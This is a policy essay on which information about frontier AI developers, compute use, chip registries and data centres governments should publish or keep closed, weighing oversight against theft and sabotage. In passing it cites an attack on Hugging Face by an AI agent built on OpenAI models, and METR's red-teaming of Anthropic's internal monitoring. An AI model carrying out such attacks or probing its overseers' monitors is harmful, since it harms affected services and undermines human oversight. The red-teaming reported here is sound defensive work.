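In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine how to put SB 53 into practice. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. But a year after it passed, they still treat basic matters as choices for the state, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

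It is hard to say how well publication works, because a framework with no required level of detail can be accurate and still tell readers very little. Some of the people behind *Trust but Verify* have a stake in the answer. One writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the closed reports, and another works for Anthropic, which has to file them.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown, so California may soon rely less on trust. The governor had already signed one bill on organisations that verify AI models and another that creates a registry of AI auditors. If that registry is public, customers could look up whether the firm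 that checked Larkfield's model is on it, and an attacker would learn only the names of firms that advertise their services.

### Disclosing how companies use AI to build AI

Publishing a risk does not reduce it unless someone acts on the information. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency is not enough by itself. The group pointed out that several companies had reported higher risks that their models could help people make biological weapons, and had found people using their models for cyberattacks.

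*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the same group proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give Washington a closer look at the practice. The Californian recommendations also call for transparency into automated AI research. Both respond to the possibility that AI systems will design their successors with little human input, which could suddenly speed up progress. A list of training runs would show such a speed-up only after the stronger models existed.

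How much such a disclosure would help attackers depends on its detail. Without helping a thief, Larkfield could report that AI agents write 90% of its research code and choose a third of its experiments, but a description of how it organises those agents would be valuable to a rival. It could give that description only to officials and publish the percentages, which would let outsiders compare companies and notice a sudden change.

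### Public figures on how companies divide their compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose requiring each company to regularly publish how it divides its compute and have an independent auditor check the figures.

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the type of job, which chips it used, how long it ran and who started it. For research jobs, the log also links to the code and data. For jobs that run a model, it includes the model's name, the number of tokens processed and the text itself, unless the customer has asked the company not to keep its data.

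The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 hours, so an hour on a chip twice as fast as an H100 would count as two. AI systems and human staff sort the jobs into those that improve the company's models and those that do not, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline.

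Every two weeks, for example, the company publishes the totals, its method, its conversion rates between chips and an estimate of its errors. The public sees only percentages and a few descriptions, which the auditor checks. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an imaginary company before and after it slows its research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
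| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer conversations later used in training also count as capabilities work, so its share falls from 66% to 20%. With the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, Larkfield would have 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. Research that improves capabilities would use 21.5 million of them before the change and 6.4 million afterwards.

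The company also publishes short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities, picked at random in proportion to their compute. Suppose a capabilities project makes up 5% of the compute in that category. The chance that all 30 draws miss it is 0.95^30, or about 21%, and the chance of missing it in two reports running is about 5%. Outside researchers could read the descriptions and object that a supposed safety project looks like capabilities work, which an auditor with a less specialised background might miss. The descriptions reveal little that a rival could use, because the sample leaves out the research that companies most want to hide.

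A company could cheat by mislabelling jobs or leaving out some of its computing. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat their basic method, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities work might be using 21%. The figures would then be accurate enough to show a fall from 66% to 20%, but not to settle a dispute over a few percentage points.

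Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal consequences. They suggest starting with the frameworks that SB 53 requires, where a false statement can bring a fine, and moving later to financial reports or a dedicated law. They expect chief executives would check the figures more carefully if held responsible for them.

The disclosures are part of the two researchers' larger campaign to get companies to slow down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a version of the proposal on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call this estimate rough, think the delay is probably too short to prevent disaster, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail. A reader who rejects all of this can still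 find the disclosed figures useful.

The strongest reason to publish these reports is that rival companies need to see them. Larkfield may be willing to slow its research if its competitors do the same, but it will not rely on their word. A regulator could check every company privately and announce that all had complied, but each company would then have to trust the regulator. Lifland (2026) argues in a related blog post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, that nearly any limit on AI research needs such checks because a company could otherwise break it on computers that nobody watches. He would like third-party auditors to verify the reports, ideally with government support.

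The percentages would help a thief very little, since they reveal no locations, defences or names. Rivals would learn more. If Larkfield's research share jumped from 40% to 64% in two weeks, they could guess that it had started a large training run, and roughly how large if they knew how many chips it had. Publishing quarterly averages would hide much of the timing, but it would let a company exceed a limit for several weeks before anyone noticed.

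### Chip records and training transcripts

A government that signed an international agreement on AI would want proof that other countries were keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, called "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, inspectors check it, and the data centre then shows that the recorded work leaves too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run.

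Suppose an agreement bans unreported runs above 10^26 operations. Larkfield's 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. On H100s, 10^26 operations take at least 27.8 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of that total. If Larkfield can account for more than 96.8% of its chip-hours, it could not have hidden such a run on those chips. But companies can spread one run over several data centres, so inspectors would have to add up unexplained hours across sites, including fairly small ones.

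A low-detail record might list only the number and type of chips, the hours, and whether the job was training or serving customers. It would contain nothing a thief could run, and a summary of it could be public. But an inspector couldn't tell from the record whether a job Larkfield describes as serving customers was really training. Scher and Thiergart think power readings alone probably wouldn't settle this if a determined government were trying to hide training. They are more hopeful about slowing the connections between each group of chips and the outside, which would leave enough speed for serving text to customers but not for a large training run spread across many groups.

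A full training transcript would prove much more. It contains the training data, the code and settings, and copies of the weights that the developer saved during the run. An inspector picks one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training, and checks that the result closely matches the next copy. Rounding differences between chips may prevent an exact match.

Suppose Larkfield saves 10,000 copies of its model during a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. An inspector who repeats 20 randomly chosen stretches between saved copies needs about 6 × 10^23 operations, which would take 1,000 H100 chips a week at full speed. If Larkfield had falsified a tenth of the run, the chance that the inspector would miss the falsified part in all 20 stretches is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The inspector would also have evidence of what data and methods produced the model, which a list of chip-hours can't provide.

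The transcript would be worth far more to a thief because its last saved copy of the model is practically the finished one. A rival could also learn from the data and code how to build the next one. Larkfield and anyone who received a copy would have to protect the transcript at least as carefully as Larkfield's weights. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest repeating the work in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak it, but call this "a tall order". They also describe a secure processor that could check a chip's memory against the declared job without showing the contents to anyone, and think one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years.

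Researchers could add up the chip-hours in the low-detail record and compare them with their own estimates of a company's hardware. Foreign governments could look for gaps that a regulator friendly to the company had ignored. The record should probably give yearly totals rather than figures for each run, because the dates and power use of a single run could help someone work out which building it took place in.

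Only a small group of inspectors could safely read a transcript, but Larkfield could publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that a computer calculates from the file. Any change to the file produces a different code. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the data or weights. If an inspector asked for the transcript two years later, the inspector could use the fingerprint to check that it was the same one Larkfield had when the run ended.

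## Registries of AI chips and data centres

To check that a company has accounted for all its chip-hours, an inspector needs to know how many chips the company has. A chip registry would supply that number. Like a vehicle registry, it would have an entry for each chip, updated whenever the chip's status changes. A separate list could cover the data centres that house the chips.

### What a chip entry would contain

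The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, proposed a registry of exported chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, could not reliably tell where controlled chips were supposed to be once they had left the country. Exporters would report their sales, and owners would report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. A few months later, The Next Web (2024) reported on a wider version, in which every chip would carry a unique identifier and an international registry would track chips on their way to AI supercomputers.

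| Field | What officials could do with it | What a criminal could do with it if it were public |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Check that a chip is the one its owner declared | Put a genuine number on a fake or stolen chip |
| Owner | Find out who answers for the chip | Pick out small companies with expensive hardware |
| Location | Send an inspector | Plan a theft |
| Transfers | Follow a chip through a chain of resellers | Find resellers who ask few questions |
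| Disposal | Catch owners who write off chips they have sold | Very little |

Smuggling is the main reason to build such a registry. In 2023 CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring between a few hundred and a few thousand controlled chips into China that year, but thought an organised effort could bring in tens of thousands a year. Its 2025 paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* concluded that smuggling had probably grown large enough to undermine the controls significantly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that wants stricter controls, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were diverted to China in 2024. These figures are uncertain, partly because nobody has a full list of chips to compare with the ones that legitimate buyers still hold.

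A registry could also alert officials to a large group of undeclared chips. Ten thousand H100s could in theory pass 10^26 operations in about four months, so losing track of that many would matter even if no single buyer had lost more than a few hundred.

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need to check that the others were complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that checking declared data centres is not enough, because a country could break the agreement in a hidden one. If factories reported every chip they made, inspectors could subtract the chips found at declared sites to see how many were unaccounted for.

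### Inspecting a sample

CNAS calculated that officials could check a random sample of chips, since they could not inspect every one. Every two weeks the bureau would pick serial numbers and tell the owners to mail those chips to a regional American trade office. The deadline would be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China first. Staff would check the serial number, look for signs of tampering and return the chip within a day or two.

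Suppose owners have registered a million chips and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, or 1%. Each chip the bureau picks has a 99% chance of being where it should be, so the chance that *n* inspections find nothing wrong is 0.99^*n*, which falls to 10% after 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. At $200 each, they would cost $92,000. CNAS estimated that the whole programme would cost about $11 million a year, most of it for staff.

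Small losses are much harder to find. If smugglers had taken 1,000 chips, the bureau would need to inspect about 2,300 chips for the same 90% chance of noticing. If they had taken 100, it would need to inspect about 23,000, and two rounds of that size a year would exceed the 30,000 inspections CNAS budgeted for. CNAS could accept this because a developer needs thousands of chips to train a leading model.

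A dishonest owner would probably use the disposal field to hide chip sales. CNAS estimated that about 5% of chips in heavy use might fail each year. A company with 20,000 chips could therefore report 1,000 as scrapped without attracting attention, and if only 600 had failed, it could sell the other 400. Officials could make this harder by asking owners to hand in the broken chips.

The bureau would have to keep secret which chips it planned to call in next, but it could publish how many it had called in and how many never arrived. Those figures would let outsiders judge whether the export controls were working without helping thieves.

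Congress has considered a more automatic check, the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 in response to smuggling, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the think tank CSIS. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which endorsed the bill, says it requires location verification for AI chips, which can be done without changing the hardware.

One way to verify a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can only delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away. Regular checks would show whoever collected the answers where the chips currently were and which sites were filling up. This record would need better protection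 than a list of delivery addresses, which goes out of date.

### Buyers who act for someone else

The buyer's name is of little use if the buyer is acting for another company. According to CSIS, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most of the world's advanced chips. If the allegation is right, a registry that copied customer names from TSMC's order books would have listed the front companies instead of Huawei. A registry that covered only chips exported by American companies would have missed the orders, which is an argument for starting registration at the factory, whatever country it is in.

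Ownership details help most when several buyers belong to the same person. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspection as long as that part of the market stayed small. A smuggler could set up 125 companies and buy eight chips through each, for a total of 1,000. A registry of company names alone would show officials 125 small customers. If every buyer also had to declare its beneficial owner, officials would see either one person behind all the companies or 125 people who had each spent about $320,000, at CNAS's assumed price of $40,000 a chip.

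This check became harder in the United States when the Treasury exempted domestic companies from its ownership registry, so the chip registry would have to ask companies itself who owns them.

Officials can compare the owners listed in a registry without publishing their names, but exporters may also need some of the results. Before shipping 500 chips to an unknown trading company, an exporter would want to know whether the company's owner had run another company that lost chips last year. The registry could warn the exporter without disclosing the rest of the entry. It could also let buyers of second-hand chips enter a serial number to check whether anyone had reported the chip missing. Neither service would let thieves browse the registry for addresses.

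Theft is the strongest reason to keep the location field private. A hundred chips at $40,000 each are worth $4 million and would fit in a van. The largest holders are already well known and can afford guards. A complete public list would mostly reveal universities, start-ups and small cloud companies that few criminals know about.

### Data centres as targets in two wars

Armies have also attacked data centres in 2026, so the security argument is stronger than it was when McKernon and colleagues proposed a model registry in 2024. Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in March damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire systems did further damage (Fortune, 2026).

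In July, Iranian state-linked media said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran had an interest in making the damage sound complete. On 30 November, Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reported that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had threatened American-linked data centres in the region if the United States ordered new strikes on Iran.

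Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centres. From 8 October, Ukraine struck three of the six that belong to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported that two of them stopped working. Some customers could not access their money, people in three Central Asian countries could not order taxis, and the attacks disrupted a service that diabetics use to monitor their blood sugar.

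The damaged data centres held three supercomputers that Yandex uses for AI training and other work, and it was unclear whether the machines had survived. They run on Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A few days later Ukraine hit another data centre, which Russia's largest bank was building.

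### Whether public information helped the attackers

None of these reports shows that Iran or Ukraine found a target in a public list or on a public map. One case suggests that keeping a site's location secret did not stop Iran from learning it. Iran's April video about the Stargate campus included a map of the site. Reuters reported that two people had confirmed the location, which was not publicly known, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

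States can find buildings without a registry. Crowe (2026), in *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases*, quotes the investigative group Bellingcat on reports that Iran used Russian intelligence, including satellite pictures, to identify American troops, ships and aircraft. Bellingcat also found that public maps name individual buildings inside American bases, such as headquarters and living quarters. It did not show that Iran had used the maps, and its findings concern bases, but a registry could reveal similar details about data centres. If it named each site's main customers, it would show whose models run there, which a picture of the building does not.

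Yandex had published the locations of its supercomputers on its own blog, which the Council on Foreign Relations article cites. On the day of the first strike, the Russian outlet Verstka noticed that Yandex's map service had blurred four of the company's data centres and did not show them when a user searched for their addresses. A report by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, *"Яндекс" приховав на картах дата-центри у чотирьох областях РФ*, adds that nobody knew when the company had hidden them. The blurring either failed to protect the data centre that burned that day or came after Ukraine already had the information it needed to strike it.

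Blurring satellite images also limits public scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists, which uses such images to monitor weapons, objected in *Now You Don't* (2026) that Google had agreed to hide large areas of its imagery at governments' request. It called this a direct threat to the public's ability to scrutinise what governments do. If data centres were also hidden at governments' request, outsiders would lose their main means of checking what companies say about them.

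The experience of Iran and Russia is less relevant to weaker attackers. A terrorist group or a lone saboteur has no spy satellites and no ally to provide satellite images, so a public list could save them a good deal of work. These attackers are also the most likely to be stopped by a fence and a few guards.

In response, the Emirati government is reportedly dividing the planned 26-square-kilometre campus among several sites and considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. Officials seem to assume that an enemy will know where a large site is. But smaller sites, possibly underground, would be easier to hide than one large campus, so their addresses may be worth keeping secret, even though the original campus's address was not.

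### What satellites and permits already show

Epoch AI publishes what it finds about the largest sites. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other companies' databases. They then search satellite images of the area for buildings that look like data centres, which usually have rows of cooling units and backup generators outside. In one case they knew only the county. They noticed a large area of freshly cleared land there and found that the buildings matched an Amazon site they had already identified elsewhere.

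Epoch AI estimates how many chips a data centre holds from its cooling equipment. Computers turn almost all the power they use into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power they draw. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and the fans on each one, and compares them with the specifications of hundreds of products. If this gives 100 megawatts for one building, each chip draws one kilowatt, and the rest of the equipment adds another 74% (Epoch AI's allowance), the building holds about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the number of chips is probably between 41,000 and 80,000.

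Local permits improve the estimates. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI uses AI tools to find these files, although some local governments do not put them online. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes how the company, which sells data on energy projects, also went through hundreds of permit files in states such as Virginia, Texas and California.

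By late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, as the largest by computing power. On 3 December it estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true figure lay between 30% and 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covered only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025, mostly from company announcements and existing lists. The two projects counted different things, but the comparison suggests public tracking has become much more complete in less than two years.

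The researchers hold very little back. Epoch AI publishes its pictures and formulas. Pilz and colleagues did withhold the names of the compilations where they found Chinese systems, perhaps to keep the Chinese authorities from taking those compilations offline.

Some trackers charge for their data. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a detailed model of data centres that it does not publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A hostile state could probably buy it through a front company, but most residents' groups could not afford it.

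An official list of the largest sites would therefore give an attacker almost no new information. It would help researchers more, because it would replace a wide estimated range for each site's power with one figure. Whether a building holds 41,000 chips or 80,000 makes no difference to a saboteur, but it matters to someone calculating whether a country has kept a promise to limit AI training.

### What the satellites miss

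Epoch AI warns that it can miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. Some buildings have no visible cooling fans, including those of Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even when Epoch AI has measured a site well, outsiders often cannot tell which developer uses it or how much of it, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies.

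These gaps matter most to an inspector looking for an undeclared cluster. By the same arithmetic as before, 10,000 chips need about 17 megawatts, well below the size of site that Epoch AI expects to find. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat satellite pictures as a supplement to stronger evidence from security features built into chips, devices attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. A chip registry would help with all of these, because inspectors would know how many chips to look for.

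The missing information would also help attackers most if published, as with the ten unmarked buildings in the earlier example. If an entry named the developer renting space in such a building, a thief could learn whose model weights might be inside.

Permit files raise a separate problem because some include building plans. RAND found that attackers usually have most trouble learning a site's layout and defences. A government worried about sabotage could make the plans available only in a reading room, as the United States did with accident scenarios for chemical plants, and leave the owner's name and pollution figures online.

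### Energy, water and the people next door

The Newsweek report on Iran's threats also noted that protests over data centres had spread across the United States. Residents want to know how much electricity and water a site uses and who is behind it, but companies often make their involvement hard to discover. Cleanview writes that developers keep planned data centres under opaque holding companies for as long as they can, such as Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta.

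A company that hides its name when buying land for a data centre is using the same method Mary used to buy a house, but its motive is more ordinary. A well-known buyer may have to pay more if the seller knows who it is, and its rivals would like to know its plans. But a town deciding whether to supply a new customer with water can reasonably ask who the customer is. Naming the customer early would hardly help a saboteur, because the building will soon be visible from the road.

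Annual electricity figures are about as harmless. A data centre with a capacity of 100 megawatts might use 70 on average, since Epoch AI puts typical consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity. That is as much as about 58,000 homes use, based on Pilz and colleagues' comparison of a supercomputer with households. Residents could use the number in an argument over a new power line, and an attacker could already estimate it from the cooling equipment. Daily figures would be riskier, because a jump in consumption could show when a training run had started.

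The EU collects this information but publishes little of it. A 2023 directive on energy efficiency requires data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report annual figures such as energy and water use. The 2024 regulation that set up the EU's database lets the public see totals for each country and the EU as a whole, but keeps the figures for individual data centres confidential to protect the owners' commercial interests.

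A data centre with about 290 one-kilowatt chips would reach the reporting threshold for the EU's database, so the database probably includes thousands of chips at sites that no satellite search would notice. Publishing it in full would give attackers a list of these small sites. But officials defend the secrecy on commercial grounds, and it covers large sites as well as small ones. A resident who lives beside a 100-megawatt data centre can find her country's total data-centre water use in the database, but not how much water the data centre next door used.

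Governments can use national totals to plan their power grids, and voters can use them to see whether demand is growing faster than supply. Researchers could also compare the totals with Epoch AI's estimates and notice if a country's official figure was far too low, but they could not tell from the totals which company had under-reported.

### The comparison with nuclear material

McKernon and colleagues compared registries of AI models with national accounts of nuclear material, but the comparison suits chips better because someone can copy a model in hours. Chips, like uranium, come from a few plants and can't be used in two places at once.

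The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have renounced nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. Each government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, divides its plants into areas and reports what enters and leaves each area. The agency's inspectors compare the accounts with what they count and measure on site, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They design inspections around the amount that could be enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. CNAS's proposal similarly uses 10,000 chips as the smallest loss that inspectors must be almost sure to notice.

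The IAEA must keep the details of countries' nuclear material confidential. Its standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and allows it to publish even summaries of a country's material only if its board decides to and the country agrees. The agency publishes its conclusions each year, such as whether it found any sign that declared material had gone missing. Several countries have also agreed to publish yearly totals of their civil plutonium.

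This arrangement requires a lot of trust from the public but less from rival governments, which sit on the agency's board, have nationals working as inspectors, and can raise what their own intelligence services have found. Other countries could trust an international chip registry that was equally closed to the public if inspectors from rival states could examine it. They could not trust the registry that CNAS proposed, because only officials of one government would be able to read it, and that government has its own companies to protect.

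The IAEA's accounts also show that officials can report a country's total without revealing the location of each item. A chip registry could publish how many advanced chips of each type each country holds, and how many chips inspectors could not find. Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors could use serial numbers to check whether each one is present. Inspectors can never measure plutonium exactly, because some of it sticks to pipes and filters, so every plant's records contain small discrepancies that may or may not indicate theft.

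A chip registry reveals less about use than an inventory of plutonium does. Inspectors who find a country's plutonium in sealed storage know that nobody is building a bomb with it, but a registry entry for a chip does not show whether the chip is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues write that most of the technical tools for telling these uses apart still need substantial research and testing, and that rivals could probably get round them until then.

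Chips also lose their value faster than plutonium does. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, so a system that led the world would have about a sixth of the leader's power two years later. A serious thief or saboteur has little reason to care where hardware that far behind is located, so the case for keeping a registry entry secret weakens as the entry ages. The IAEA offers no guide to when a government should publish an old entry, because the plutonium it tracks will be dangerous for thousands of years.

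## Which entries to publish, restrict or keep closed

Officials can wait years to publish a chip entry, but they cannot take it back once it is public. In 2022, the EU court gave this as a reason against open access to registries of company owners, and it applies equally to AI registries. If Larkfield's security plan went online, nobody could delete every copy, so the company would have to replace the plan. The court's other reasons fit AI developers less well.

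### What carries over from the ownership ruling

The judges were protecting people's private lives and personal data, whereas most fields in an AI registry describe a company, a product or a machine. In an earlier case on farm subsidies, from 2010, which Zigo connects with the ruling, the same court struck down the online publication of payments to individuals but let it stand for companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, finds privacy "overwhelmingly not an issue" for the AI disclosures it discusses. The exceptions in Larkfield's entry would be its individual owners, its contact person and the employees who can access the weights.

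American developers would be more likely to object that a duty to publish violates their freedom of speech. According to the California report, courts more readily uphold such a duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A compute figure should pass that test easily, but a company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a disaster might not.

EU lawmakers would need a better justification than the one the judges rejected in 2022. For an AI registry, they could state which danger publishing each field reduces, and why officials could not reduce it equally well on their own.

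Ownership registries list millions of companies, so open access exposed many innocent owners to find a few guilty ones. In 2024 the American government estimated that no more than 15 companies crossed its reporting thresholds for AI. Most developers of that size are already well known, and few bystanders would appear in the registry. But the small number also helps attackers, because a spy who wants the best model weights can study every entry closely, while a kidnapper using an ownership registry has to choose among a huge number of owners.

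The judges also held that fighting money laundering is mainly a task for public authorities and for businesses with legal duties, such as banks. No profession has a comparable, long-established legal duty to check AI developers, and the EU's AI Office has few staff. The California report argues that policy should often favour public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms.

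Supporters of openness can therefore say that officials need more outside help with AI than with money laundering, and that the public can provide it with little loss of privacy for anyone. Vetted outsiders might provide some of that help, but several EU registries took months to give access even to a well-known anti-corruption group.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that the possible loss is bigger and just as permanent. If a published security plan helps a thief copy Larkfield's weights, the thief has the model for good, and everyone else bears the consequences of how he uses it. An official who wrongly keeps a field closed can open it next year. This is a good reason to keep sensitive fields closed at first, but only if somebody does open them later. McKernon and colleagues set no date for opening their confidential registry, and the US Treasury plans to delete ownership data that the public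 has never seen. The law that creates a registry should set the date or condition for opening each closed field.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose Larkfield's entry has ten fields. The company has finished training a model that it uses internally but has not yet released. It keeps one copy of the weights on a large campus and another in a small, unmarked building.

| Field | What outsiders could do with it | What publication adds for an attacker | Who should read it |
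|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the model | Ask whether the developer has met its duties | Almost nothing after release | Public at release, or after 90 days of internal use |
| Developer | Know who is responsible | Nothing | Public |
| Owners | Find conflicts of interest and foreign influence | Names of rich people who are not well known | Organisations and controlling individuals public, other individuals for vetted readers |
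| Training compute | Check which laws apply | Almost nothing, though rivals learn a little | Public, as a range |
| Test results | Compare developers and notice missing tests | Ways around the model's safeguards | Scores public, methods closed until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Security measures | See whether protection keeps up with the model's abilities | How to avoid alarms | Rating public after time to improve, details for inspectors on site |
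| Staff with access | Judge how many people could leak the weights | Whom to bribe or threaten | Approximate number public, names kept by the company |
| Chip numbers | Check claims about compute | Little from a company total, more from small sites | Company total public, each site's number for officials |
| Site | Question energy and water use | The location of hidden buildings | Large sites public, only the region for small ones |
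| Incidents | Check whether the developer keeps its promises | How to repeat an attack that still works | Summary public within weeks, details after the repair |

People can disagree about when to publish the first field. A model can do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face by an agent running on OpenAI models showed. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report every 90 days on the models they use internally, or sooner if that use changes significantly. They also warn that rivals may speed up their research when they see a competitor shift computing power towards internal work. Someone more worried about unreleased models than about a race between companies would publish Larkfield's entry on the day training ends.

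Ownership is the only field to which the EU court's reasoning applies almost unchanged. Britain would publish all owners, and New York has not settled whether its list will name any. Under the arrangement in the table, the public would see Larkfield's founder, the venture fund and the foreign government's investment company, but only vetted readers would see a person who holds a stake through the fund. A British official could fairly object that the public most needs to see the wealthy people who hide behind funds.

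*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn about training runs, hardware and data centre locations. Test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, though a developer would receive them only if it contributed its own. The public would receive no reports.

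That is too restrictive for test scores. The California report notes that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm of smoking while the companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. Officials who read Larkfield's bad results in confidence might act on them, but customers would still hear only the company's version. Kolt and colleagues raise the serious objection that a duty to report results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. Officials could reduce the temptation by publishing a standard list of tests and showing which ones each developer skipped. Another objection is that criminals could use high hacking scores to choose which model to try. Someone persuaded by that might publish only whether the model crossed a danger threshold.

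Kolt and colleagues would also let developers see one another's security standards, including encryption, access controls and staff screening. Companies could learn from this, but if 15 developers each held all 15 descriptions, there would be 225 copies to protect. According to Charnock and colleagues, describing the training methods that shape a model's behaviour seldom reveals a weakness, but describing the systems that catch violations can. Larkfield can get expert criticism of its monitoring without circulating the details. For example, David Rein of the AI testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

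For staff with access, Charnock and colleagues ask only for an approximate number of employees and their seniority. A government that wanted to screen those employees for links to foreign intelligence services would need their names. It could check the names and then delete them, so no registry would hold a list of people to bribe.

Kolt and colleagues suggest sending every data centre address to governments alone. This would hide little about Larkfield's campus, which anyone can find in satellite images, but it makes more sense for the small building. Whether or not an address is published, officials should not publicly disclose which buildings hold the weights, because satellite images cannot show that.

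Naming developers in incident reports helps hold them accountable, but may make them less honest about what went wrong. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses as well as actual harm, and suggest removing names before other companies and experts read the reports. NASA collects aviation safety reports in confidence for the same reason. With only 15 developers, though, readers could often guess which one was involved, and Kolt and colleagues admit that anonymity may fail. Larkfield's name could appear with any incident that harmed someone outside the company, while near misses stayed anonymous. A customer might reasonably want Larkfield named in near misses too, since a long series of them is a warning.

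### Ranges, regions and delays

A registry can publish a range instead of an exact figure. If Larkfield's public entry lists its compute as between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations, everyone can see that the American thresholds apply. A rival who learned the amount of training data could work out only that the model has between about 170 billion and 830 billion parameters, whereas the exact compute figure would point to 500 billion. One range has to end and the next begin at the legal threshold, because rounding would turn 9.6 × 10^25 into 10^26 and make the law appear to cover a model that it does not. Ranges also hide change, since a developer could triple its compute from 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 without moving to another range.

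An entry can give a region instead of an address, but this hides a building only if the region contains others like it. If Larkfield's region has 40 data centres, a thief would have many to search, but if it has only one, naming the region reveals the location. Officials could merge regions until each contained at least 20 plausible buildings. Other details in the entry could still narrow the list to one, so a test team should try to find the building before officials publish the entry.

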